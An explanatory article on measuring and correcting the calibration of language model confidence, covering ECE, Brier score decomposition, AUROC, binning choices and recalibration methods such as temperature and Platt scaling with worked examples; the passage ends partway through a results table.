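# Calibration of language model confidence and how training affects it

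## What calibrated confidence means

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, on 80% of the days when she gives 80%, and so on. Meteorologists and statisticians used the idea for decades before researchers applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can also assign a probability that its answer is right, and if the model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it assigns 70% are right.

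Weather forecasters can be well calibrated, though not at every probability. Murphy and Winkler reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that US forecasters could give reliable rain probabilities. Bickel and Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008) compared 14 months of the channel's forecasts for 42 places with the recorded rainfall. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but when the channel forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

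For a model that picks an answer and attaches a confidence to it, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The formula means that among the answers with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. The probability is taken over all the questions the model might face, which nobody can observe. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives the version for a finite test, in which the share of correct answers among those with confidence c must equal c.

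### A thousand answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives only three different levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 400 | 80% | +10 points |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 90 | 45% | −15 points |
| All answers (average 0.69) | 1,000 | 670 | 67% | +2 points |

At 0.9 the model is overconfident, with 400 of 500 answers correct where its confidence implied 450. At 0.6 it is calibrated. At 0.3 it is underconfident, with 90 correct answers where its confidence implied 60. The bottom row looks much better than the 0.9 and 0.3 rows because the shortfall of 50 correct answers at 0.9 and the excess of 30 at 0.3 mostly cancel. Average confidence can therefore be close to average accuracy even when a model is badly calibrated at both high and low confidence.

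A reliability diagram plots the same table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. The model above has points at (0.9, 0.8), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.45). A calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents. Here the overconfident point represents 500 answers and the underconfident one 200, but a reader could not tell that from the diagram.

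### Accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it does not determine calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. A model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 95% of the time is much more accurate but poorly calibrated. Similarly, rain is harder to predict nine days ahead than this afternoon, but Bickel and Kim note that there is no reason for calibration to get worse at longer range. A forecaster who knows little about next week can give probabilities near the usual frequency of rain, and these can be perfectly calibrated.

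Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of the confidence values themselves. People confuse it with calibration more often than they confuse accuracy with calibration. Two invented forecasters help show how discrimination and calibration differ. Each assigns a new confidence to each of the 1,000 answers in the table.

The constant forecaster gives every answer 0.67, and 670 of the answers are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) makes the same point about a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day, and who is calibrated without his forecasts being good for that reason alone.

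The inflating forecaster gives 0.99 to each of the 670 correct answers and 0.90 to each of the 330 wrong ones. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, so discrimination is perfect. But the forecaster is poorly calibrated. Its average confidence is 96% while its accuracy is 67%, and none of the answers marked 0.90 are right. Someone who knew about the inflation could separate the correct answers from the wrong ones perfectly with a cutoff at 0.95. Without that knowledge, a reader who took 0.90 to mean a 90% chance of being right would accept all 330 wrong answers.

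The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The inflating forecaster scores 1 and the constant forecaster scores 0.5, which is chance. The model in the table scores about 0.67, which equals its accuracy only by coincidence. Changing its confidence levels from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45 would calibrate it perfectly on these questions without changing its answers, accuracy or AUROC.

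Even specialists easily lose the distinction between calibration and discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for calibration by comparing two models that are both right 90% of the time, and they prefer the one whose errors carry a warning. But a model with that accuracy that gives every answer 0.9 confidence is also calibrated, and its errors carry no warning. Their preferred model is useful because it has both calibration and discrimination, which *CALIBER* (2026) calls "absolute calibration" and "failure prediction". Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers, is zero for the model that always gives 0.9, but the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, is not.

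### A property of sets

A single answer can't show that a confidence of 0.9 was correct, whether the answer is right or wrong. A user also can't tell from the table whether a particular answer is among the 400 correct ones or the 100 wrong ones. Dawid adds that there is no need to suppose that a given day has a "true" probability of rain which the forecaster is trying to guess, and he doubts that different forecasters would agree on how to define it. The frequencies over many days are enough to assess calibration.

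Forecasts of 0% and 100% are an exception. One dry day after a 100% forecast of rain is enough to spoil calibration at that value, which Bickel and Kim take as a good reason never to forecast exactly 0% or 100%. In practice, rounding complicates this, because a displayed confidence of 1.00 can stand for anything from 0.995 upwards. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that return a decision with a confidence score, counted 728 answers in Portuguese with a displayed confidence of 1.00, of which 724 were correct. Given the rounding, the four errors are compatible with calibration.

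Calibration also depends on which questions are in the set. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Overall, the models averaged 88% confidence in their preferred answers and got 79% right, so they were overconfident by nine points. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, while all but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from a college admission test.

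Question sets like these differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the researchers built a test that varies only difficulty. They told each model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked it to guess the age of death and give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for each guess. With a margin of one year, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the real probability was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose as the questions got easier, but by less than the real probability did. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect, meaning overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

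Given these numbers, a test with about 32% one-year questions and 68% twenty-year questions would make the models look calibrated. Average confidence and average accuracy would both be about 66%, even though the models misjudge their chances on both kinds of question. Other mixtures could make the same models look overconfident or underconfident. Calling a model calibrated therefore means only that it is calibrated on questions like those in the test.

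Measured calibration also depends on how the test questions are chosen. Dawid lets the tester choose the days for checking a forecaster by almost any rule that uses only what was known before the outcome. A tester who saw the outcomes first could pick only dry days, and every forecaster who gave any chance of rain on those days would look bad. A test made up of questions that a model has already answered wrongly has the same defect, since the model's accuracy on it is zero by construction and any confidence above zero counts as overconfidence.

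### Where the confidence comes from

So far we have treated confidence as a number that comes with the answer. There are several ways to get this number from a language model, and most of them start from how the model produces text.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that each token comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then usually samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

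A setting called temperature changes how random the draw is. The program divides every score z by the temperature T before it converts the scores to probabilities, so that token i gets

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum over all tokens j.

In the example, the probability of "all" is 0.44 at temperature 1. It rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, and falls to 0.27 at 10. Changing the temperature does not change the order of the four words or what the model has learned. A token probability is therefore meaningful as confidence only if the reader knows the temperature used to compute it.

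There is a second complication. A token probability concerns which text comes next, and one correct answer can take many forms. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the case of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which compete for probability although both are right. They avoided the problem by showing the model lettered options, so that each answer corresponds to one label. The main sources of a confidence number are these:

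- Answer-label probability: the probability the model gives to the token that names an option, such as "B".
- Sampled confidence: the share of a model's repeated answers to one question that agree in meaning with its most common answer.
- P(True): the probability the model gives to "true" when someone asks it whether a proposed answer is correct.
- P(IK), for "I know": an estimate, made before any answer, of the probability that the model will answer correctly, which the model has to learn in separate training.
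- Stated number: a figure the model writes in its answer, such as "80%".
- Words: phrases such as "almost certainly" or "I'm not sure", which a reader or a researcher has to translate into a number.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model may have well calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, and that users normally see only the text. A claim about a model's calibration therefore needs to specify which signal and which questions it covers. Stated confidence is faithful if it matches the model's internal uncertainty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes this from matching the facts. A model that writes "almost certainly" when nearly all its samples agree is faithful even if the answer they agree on is false.

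### The stages of training

All these signals depend on the model's weights, the internal numbers that developers adjust in several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on example requests paired with good responses. In preference training, they push the model towards responses that people, or a reward model that imitates people's judgments, prefer. In correctness-reward training, the model attempts questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and an automatic check rewards it when the answer is right.

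Not every model goes through all four stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later ones, notes that developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference training and go straight from instruction tuning to correctness rewards.

Pretraining scores the model's probabilities directly, since the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In correctness-reward training, as *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes it, the reward depends only on the response and the reference answer, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

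## Measuring calibration error and the mistakes to avoid

To reduce a reliability diagram to one number, researchers sort a model's answers into bins, which are groups of answers with similar confidence, and measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. The most common summary of these gaps is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, with the sum over all bins b.

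Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of the bin's answers that are correct and conf(b) is their average confidence. In the table of 1,000 answers, each of the three confidence levels can serve as a bin. The gaps are 0.10, 0 and 0.15, and the bins hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the answers, so

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.08.

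The ECE of 0.08 is four times the 0.02 difference between average confidence and accuracy, because ECE adds the absolute sizes of the gaps and those in opposite directions don't cancel. For the same reason, you can't tell from the ECE alone whether the model is overconfident, underconfident or, as here, both.

### The Brier score and its three parts

With p for the confidence in an answer and y for its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), the formula for the Brier score is

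Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p(i) − y(i))², with the sum over all answers i.

A correct answer with confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. In the table, the answers at 0.9 average 0.17, those at 0.6 average 0.24 and those at 0.3 average 0.27. The overall average is 0.211, and lower is better.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split this score into three parts in 1973. Writing acc for the overall accuracy of 0.67, the parts are:

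| Part | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Σ (n(b) / N) × (conf(b) − acc(b))² | 0.0095 |
| Resolution | Σ (n(b) / N) × (acc(b) − acc)² | 0.0196 |
| Uncertainty | acc × (1 − acc) | 0.2211 |

The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty: 0.0095 − 0.0196 + 0.2211 = 0.2110. The sum is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, as they do here. Reliability is the calibration error in squared form. Resolution is a form of discrimination that measures how widely accuracy in the bins varies around the overall average. Higher resolution lowers the score.

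Most of the 0.211 Brier score is uncertainty. In weather forecasting, this part depends only on how often it rains, so it is the same for every forecaster on the same days. For a language model, the outcome is whether its own answer was right, so this part can differ between models even on the same questions. A model that is right 90% of the time has an uncertainty of 0.09, while one that is right 67% of the time has 0.22. A model's Brier score can therefore fall because its answers improved, even if its confidence estimates did not.

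The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If an answer's real chance of being right is q and the model reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. This property also makes proper scoring rules useful as training rewards. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as the constant forecaster from the previous section shows.

### What AUROC adds

The same 1,000 answers, with four different ways of assigning confidence to them, give these scores:

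| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, as in the table | 0.08 | 0.211 | 0.67 |
| The same groups at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 for every answer | 0 | 0.221 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 if correct, 0.90 if wrong | 0.30 | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The second and third rows have the same ECE but different AUROC. AUROC helps show whether someone can use the confidence to decide which answers to accept. With the original table, a user who accepts only the answers at 0.9 gets 80% of them right instead of 67%, but leaves half the questions unanswered. Researchers plot this trade-off as an accuracy-rejection curve.

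AUROC uses only the ranking of confidence values, so the first two rows tie. It also depends heavily on the mix of questions. A model might give 0.9 confidence to each of 500 easy questions and get 90% right, and give 0.5 to each of 500 hard ones and get 50% right. Its AUROC over all 1,000 is about 0.74, although its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones within either set. Kadavath and colleagues sometimes saw better discrimination come with worse calibration, and they reported the Brier score because it combines the two.

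### A calibrated model does not score zero

ECE is biased upward, and the bias matters most for well-calibrated models. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, its confidences all lie close to 0.8, and 1,000 of its answers are sorted into ten bins of 100. Each bin should contain about 80 correct answers, but by chance one might have 76 and another 83. The standard deviation of a bin's share correct is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and the average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times that. Because ECE averages absolute gaps, these chance deviations don't cancel out, and the model scores about 0.03 instead of 0. With the same ten bins, it would score about 0.10 on 100 answers and about 0.01 on 10,000.

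*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) used simulations with a known true error and found that the binned estimate is most biased for perfectly calibrated models. If a bin's true gap is zero, chance can only make it look bigger, whereas chance makes a large gap look smaller about as often as bigger. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for the squared version of the error, the bias of the binned estimate fades as the sample grows only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

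Small differences between small ECEs mean little. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) compares ways to adjust the confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Three methods reach ECEs of 0.0228, 0.0234 and 0.0266, and the table marks the first as the best. But each ECE is uncertain by about 0.02, so the ranking of the three could easily be chance. The unadjusted model's ECE of 0.1355 is clearly worse than all three.

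A researcher can check whether a measured ECE reflects real miscalibration by simulating a calibrated model. The simulation keeps the confidence values, marks each answer correct at random with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes the ECE, repeating this many times. For the table of 1,000 answers, the simulated ECE would average about 0.017. The observed 0.08 is far above that, so the table's model is miscalibrated.

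### How the bins change the result

Binning can also make the calibration error look too small, because the gaps for overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin partly cancel. With a single bin for the whole table, the ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.02. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, apart from sampling noise, binning can never make the calibration error look larger than it is. They also show that for any choice of bins, there is a possible set of questions on which the binned error is zero while the real error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1.

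They then tested a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after adjusting its confidence. With the 15 bins that Guo and colleagues had used, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02. With finer bins, it was at least twice as large. The increase was statistically significant on 25,000 images, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it.

Using few bins can hide real error, while many bins add noise that looks like error. The placement of the bins matters too. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, while equal-count bins (also called equal-mass bins) each hold the same number of answers. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that modern classifiers make most predictions with high confidence, so one or two equal-width bins often determine nearly all of the ECE. On a four-option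 question, the most probable option has a probability of at least 0.25, so the lowest two of ten equal-width bins are always empty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-count bins for this reason and sets their number by a formula, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 questions.

The choice can change the result considerably. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to state its confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,000 MMLU questions and computed the ECE of the same answers in several ways:

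| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| 10 equal-width | 0.082 |
| 15 equal-width | 0.095 |
| 20 equal-width | 0.102 |
| 10 equal-count | 0.051 |

The highest value is twice the lowest, although the answers and confidences did not change. This happens because models mostly state a few round numbers. Across the six main models that Dai and Wang tested, the three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of responses. When hundreds of answers share the value 95, a small shift in a bin's edge can move all of them into another bin. With equal-count bins, either answers with identical confidence are split between bins or the counts become unequal. For stated confidence, it is often simpler to group answers by the number the model gave, as in the table of 1,000 answers, and merge only the rare values.

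Not all results are this sensitive to the number of bins. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, recomputed its ECEs with 5 to 25 bins. With 10 or more bins, the ECE of Meta's Llama 3 in languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. This stability is expected if a model is overconfident at nearly every level, because when confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, however many bins there are. The number of bins matters most when the errors are small or go in both directions.

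*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* recommends equal-count bins, which came closer to the true error in its simulations. It also proposes ECE-sweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. This method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which is reasonable for most models but would be wrong for one whose most confident answers are its worst. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its measurements of language models.

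### The top answer or every option

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can score only the option the model considers most probable, or treat each option as a separate prediction with its own confidence. Kadavath and colleagues include every option in their reliability diagrams but only the top one in their ECE, to match other published work, and they note that this makes the ECE larger. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) computes ECE over all four options. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten bins of equal width.

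Scoring every option instead of only the top answer can halve the ECE measured for the same model. For example, a model answering four-option questions might give its preferred option 0.9, split the remaining 0.1 equally between the other three, and be right 80% of the time. Scoring only the top answer gives an ECE of 0.10. When every option is scored, a quarter of the predictions are at 0.9, with a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. The other three quarters are at 0.033, and 6.7% of those options are correct, so their gap is 0.033. The ECE is then 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.033 = 0.05.

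Whether to score only the top answer or every option depends on how people will use the confidence. Someone who sees only the final answer needs that answer's confidence to be accurate. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a list of other conditions. A doctor needs the 10% to be accurate too, and top-answer scoring doesn't test it. For stated confidence or P(True), scoring every option takes more work because the researcher has to ask the model about each one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this to test whether models give low confidence to wrong answers.

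Pooling predictions can also hide calibration errors. Nixon and colleagues adjusted the confidence of an ImageNet classifier with a method that works on all classes together, and its ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015. The error computed separately for each class and then averaged fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Pooling a language model's predictions across topics can hide errors in the same way.

### Low scores that mean little

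The constant forecaster has an ECE of zero, which shows a weakness that the Brier score does not share, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.221, worse than the 0.211 of the miscalibrated model it beats on ECE. If researchers report only ECE, a training method that makes a model say "about 70%" to everything could look very successful.

ECE can also fall because the model got more answers right. Suppose a model always states 95% and is right 75% of the time, which gives an ECE of 0.20. After more training on facts, it still always states 95% but is right 90% of the time, and its ECE is 0.05. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of such deceptively low values on tasks where accuracy is high. The user benefits because "95%" is now closer to the truth, but the model is no better at judging its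 own answers, since it still gives right and wrong ones the same confidence. AUROC reveals this because it stays at 0.5, while the Brier score falls from 0.228 to 0.093.

Higher accuracy doesn't always come with lower ECE. Kadavath and colleagues compared the two across BIG Bench tasks, a large public collection of tests, and found no noticeable correlation.

ECE and the Brier score can contradict each other when a model fails at a task altogether. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, at 41.9%, but its Brier score there, 19.6%, was nearly its best among the languages other than English. A model that always had a confidence of 0.44 and was right 2% of the time would get both scores. The uncertainty part of its Brier score would be tiny because it is almost always wrong. The study concludes that calibration scores should not be interpreted where accuracy is at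 or below chance.

### Alternatives to ECE

The RMS calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n(b) / N) × (acc(b) − conf(b))² ).

For the table of 1,000 answers, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is √0.0095 = 0.097. RMS calibration error is never smaller than the ECE computed on the same bins, and it gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Its square is the reliability part of the Brier score. Kadavath and colleagues consider it better founded in theory than ECE, though less common. Nixon and colleagues recommend it because it ranked models more consistently in their tests.

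The squared form also allows a simple correction for chance. The researcher subtracts acc(b) × (1 − acc(b)) / (n(b) − 1), an estimate of how much chance alone adds, from each bin's squared gap. In the table, this lowers the squared error from 0.0095 to 0.0089 and the RMS error from 0.097 to 0.094. The correction matters more when the sample is small or there are many bins. Kumar and colleagues, who took it from meteorology, prove that with the correction, the number of answers needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of with the number of bins.

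*V-ECE* (2026) estimates the average absolute gap without bins. It uses a recalibration function, fitted on separate answers, that maps each confidence to a corrected one. The function only has to move each confidence in the right direction. In the table, a function that lowers 0.9 and raises 0.3 is enough to recover the ECE of 0.08, even if the corrected values are far off. Where the function moves a confidence in the wrong direction, the resulting error is proportional to the model's miscalibration at that point.

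Binned ECE can also jump when confidence barely changes, a problem that smooth ECE addresses. Suppose a model gives 0.499 to 500 answers that are all correct and 0.501 to 500 answers that are all wrong. Moving every confidence by 0.001, to exactly 0.5, would make the model perfectly calibrated. But ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5, so the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.501. With fifteen equal-width bins, the groups share a bin and the ECE is zero.

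Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran define the distance from calibration as the smallest average change to a model's confidences that would make it perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001. They argue that a good measure should be small when the distance is small and large when it is large, but ECE can be large even when the distance is small. Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran developed afterwards, meets both conditions. At each confidence level, it averages the differences between confidence and outcome over nearby answers, giving the nearest the most weight, and then averages the absolute values of the results. In the example, the differences in the two groups almost cancel, so smooth ECE is close to zero. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used smooth ECE to measure the calibration of sampled confidence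 in language models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Rank-calibration drops the requirement that confidence be a probability. Some measures of a model's uncertainty, such as those based on how much its sampled answers vary, can take values above 100, and ECE doesn't work for them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, call a measure rank-calibrated if lower uncertainty always goes with higher average correctness. The rank-calibration error takes, for each answer, the absolute difference between the share of answers with at least as much confidence and the share with at least as high an expected correctness, then averages these differences. It is zero for the table of 1,000 answers, because the groups are in the right order, and 0.5 for the model with 0.499 and 0.501, because the order is exactly backwards.

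Rank-calibration error and expected calibration error (ECE) are largely independent. Huang and colleagues prove that for any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence measure has the first as its rank-calibration error and the second as its ECE. If a measure's rank-calibration error is zero, a suitable conversion table could turn its scores into calibrated probabilities, but a user without that table can't tell how likely an answer scored 0.9 is to be correct.

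Rank-calibration also works when answers are partly correct. For longer answers, researchers often score the overlap with a reference answer and count the answer as correct if the score is above a chosen cut-off. Huang and colleagues varied the cut-off for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia questions. Measured by AUROC, the probability of the answer's text was a worse signal than the alternatives when the cut-off was below 0.2, but the best when it was above 0.8. Rank-calibration needs no cut-off because it uses the scores directly.

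### What a calibration report should state

Many developers publish no calibration figures at all. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none that reported calibration, though they present this as an illustration and may have missed cases. When someone does report an ECE, a reader needs the following to interpret it:

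- Signal: where the confidence came from, such as answer-label probability or a stated number, and whether the score covers the top answer or every option.
- Question set: which questions the model answered and how many it got right, since accuracy alone can move the ECE.
- Sample size: how many answers the estimate rests on, and ideally what a perfectly calibrated model would score on the same number.
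- Bins: how many there were and whether they had equal width or equal counts, with results for at least one other choice.
- Interval: how much the result would vary with another sample of questions.

Researchers usually get the interval by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test answers, with repeats allowed, recompute the ECE, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues bootstrapped the difference in ECE between two conditions, using the same questions for both, which is more informative than comparing two separate intervals. Bootstrapping doesn't remove the bias from chance gaps. For the table of 1,000 answers, the middle 95% of the bootstrap values runs from about 0.06 to 0.11, extending further above the measured 0.08 than below it. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the interval would usually lie entirely above zero.

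## Recalibration after training, from image classifiers to language models

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's confidence without changing its weights. Developers fit a map on labelled answers, whose correctness is known, and the map turns each confidence the model gives into a corrected one. For example, a map could change 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in the table of 1,000 answers to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45. Developers can instead train the model to be calibrated, which changes its weights, but this takes far more computation and can also change its answers.

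The labelled answers should come from questions outside the model's training data, because a model usually does better on questions it has trained on. Testing the map requires another set of labelled answers, because a map can have an ECE of zero on the 1,000 answers used to fit it and still be inaccurate on new ones. Its value of 0.45 is estimated from only 200 of those answers, and chance alone could easily put it three or four percentage points off.

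### Four ways to fit the map

Platt scaling is the oldest of the common methods. John Platt published it in 1999 for support vector machines, an earlier kind of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. For a model that already gives a confidence p, the method converts p to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and computes the corrected confidence as

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b))).

The number a scales the log-odds, and b shifts them. The program chooses both to minimise the log loss on the labelled answers. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

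Temperature scaling fits one number, T, in the same way. For a single confidence, it is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. For a question with several options, it divides each option's score by T before converting the scores to probabilities.

Histogram binning sorts labelled answers into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the share of answers in its bin that are correct. Isotonic regression does the same, but it fits the bin edges to the data so that the corrected confidence never falls as the original rises. If 100 answers at 0.7 are 60% correct and 100 answers at 0.8 are 50% correct, it merges the two groups and gives both 0.55.

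Fitted to the table of 1,000 answers, the methods produce these corrections:

| Method | 0.9 becomes | 0.6 becomes | 0.3 becomes | ECE on the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (T = 1.64) | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling (a = 0.53, b = 0.22) | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| Histogram binning | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |

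Temperature scaling does worst here because a temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5. It corrects the 0.9 group, but it also lowers the 0.6 group, which needed no correction, and raises the 0.3 group only about halfway. Platt scaling can also shift every confidence upwards. Histogram binning can follow any pattern, but it needs more labelled answers because it estimates each bin separately.

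### A worked temperature

Suppose a model answers 100 labelled questions with four options each. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose its scores for the options are always 4, 2, 1 and 0, in some order. The correct option is the top-scoring one on 58 questions, the second on 21, the third on 13 and the last on 8. Three candidate temperatures give these results:

| Temperature | Top option | Second | Third | Last | Log loss |
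|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 1.14 |

At temperature 1 the model is overconfident by 25 points. The log loss is lowest at temperature 2, where all four probabilities match how often each option was correct. On real questions the scores vary, so a single temperature has to be a compromise. Guo and colleagues could still find the best temperature for a network in a fraction of a second.

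Dividing all the scores by the same positive number cannot change their order, so the model's preferred option stays the same. In the example, the model gets 42 questions wrong at every temperature. On 21 of them the correct option ranks second, and no temperature can move it to first. Temperature scaling makes the model's confidence more accurate without adding knowledge of the answers.

Temperature scaling can still change which questions get higher confidence than others. For example, if one question has option scores of 2.5, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 1, 0, −10 and −10, their top options get probabilities of 0.80 and 0.73 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 they get 0.54 and 0.62, because the first question has three other options that gain probability, while the second has only one that gains much. AUROC can therefore rise or fall slightly.

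When confidence is a single number, adjusting it with an increasing function doesn't change the ranking of answers or the AUROC. Huang and colleagues note that Platt scaling and isotonic regression therefore cannot fix a confidence measure that ranks answers badly, while histogram binning can. If a model's answers at 0.9 confidence are 50% correct and those at 0.6 are 80% correct, histogram binning reverses their order without changing the answers themselves.

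### Overconfident image classifiers

For some time, researchers had little reason to recalibrate neural networks, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had reported in 2005 that they typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that this no longer held. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet made fewer errors (28% against 45%), but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet.

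Guo and colleagues then varied one feature of the networks at a time. ECE grew as they made a ResNet deeper or wider. Batch normalization, a technique that steadies training, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. They do not claim that these experiments establish causes.

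Their explanation is based on the log loss, which the networks minimise in training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of a correct class from 0.9 to 0.999 cuts the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.001. On new images, some of the confident answers are wrong, and the loss is 6.9 when the correct class has a probability of 0.001, compared with 2.3 at 0.1. In one training run, the network overfitted its probabilities after a scheduled drop in the learning rate. The log loss on test images rose even though the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

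Temperature scaling corrected most of the miscalibration. The table below gives ECEs in percent, computed with 15 bins. The last two rows are for networks that classify news articles by topic.

| Network and test | Before | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
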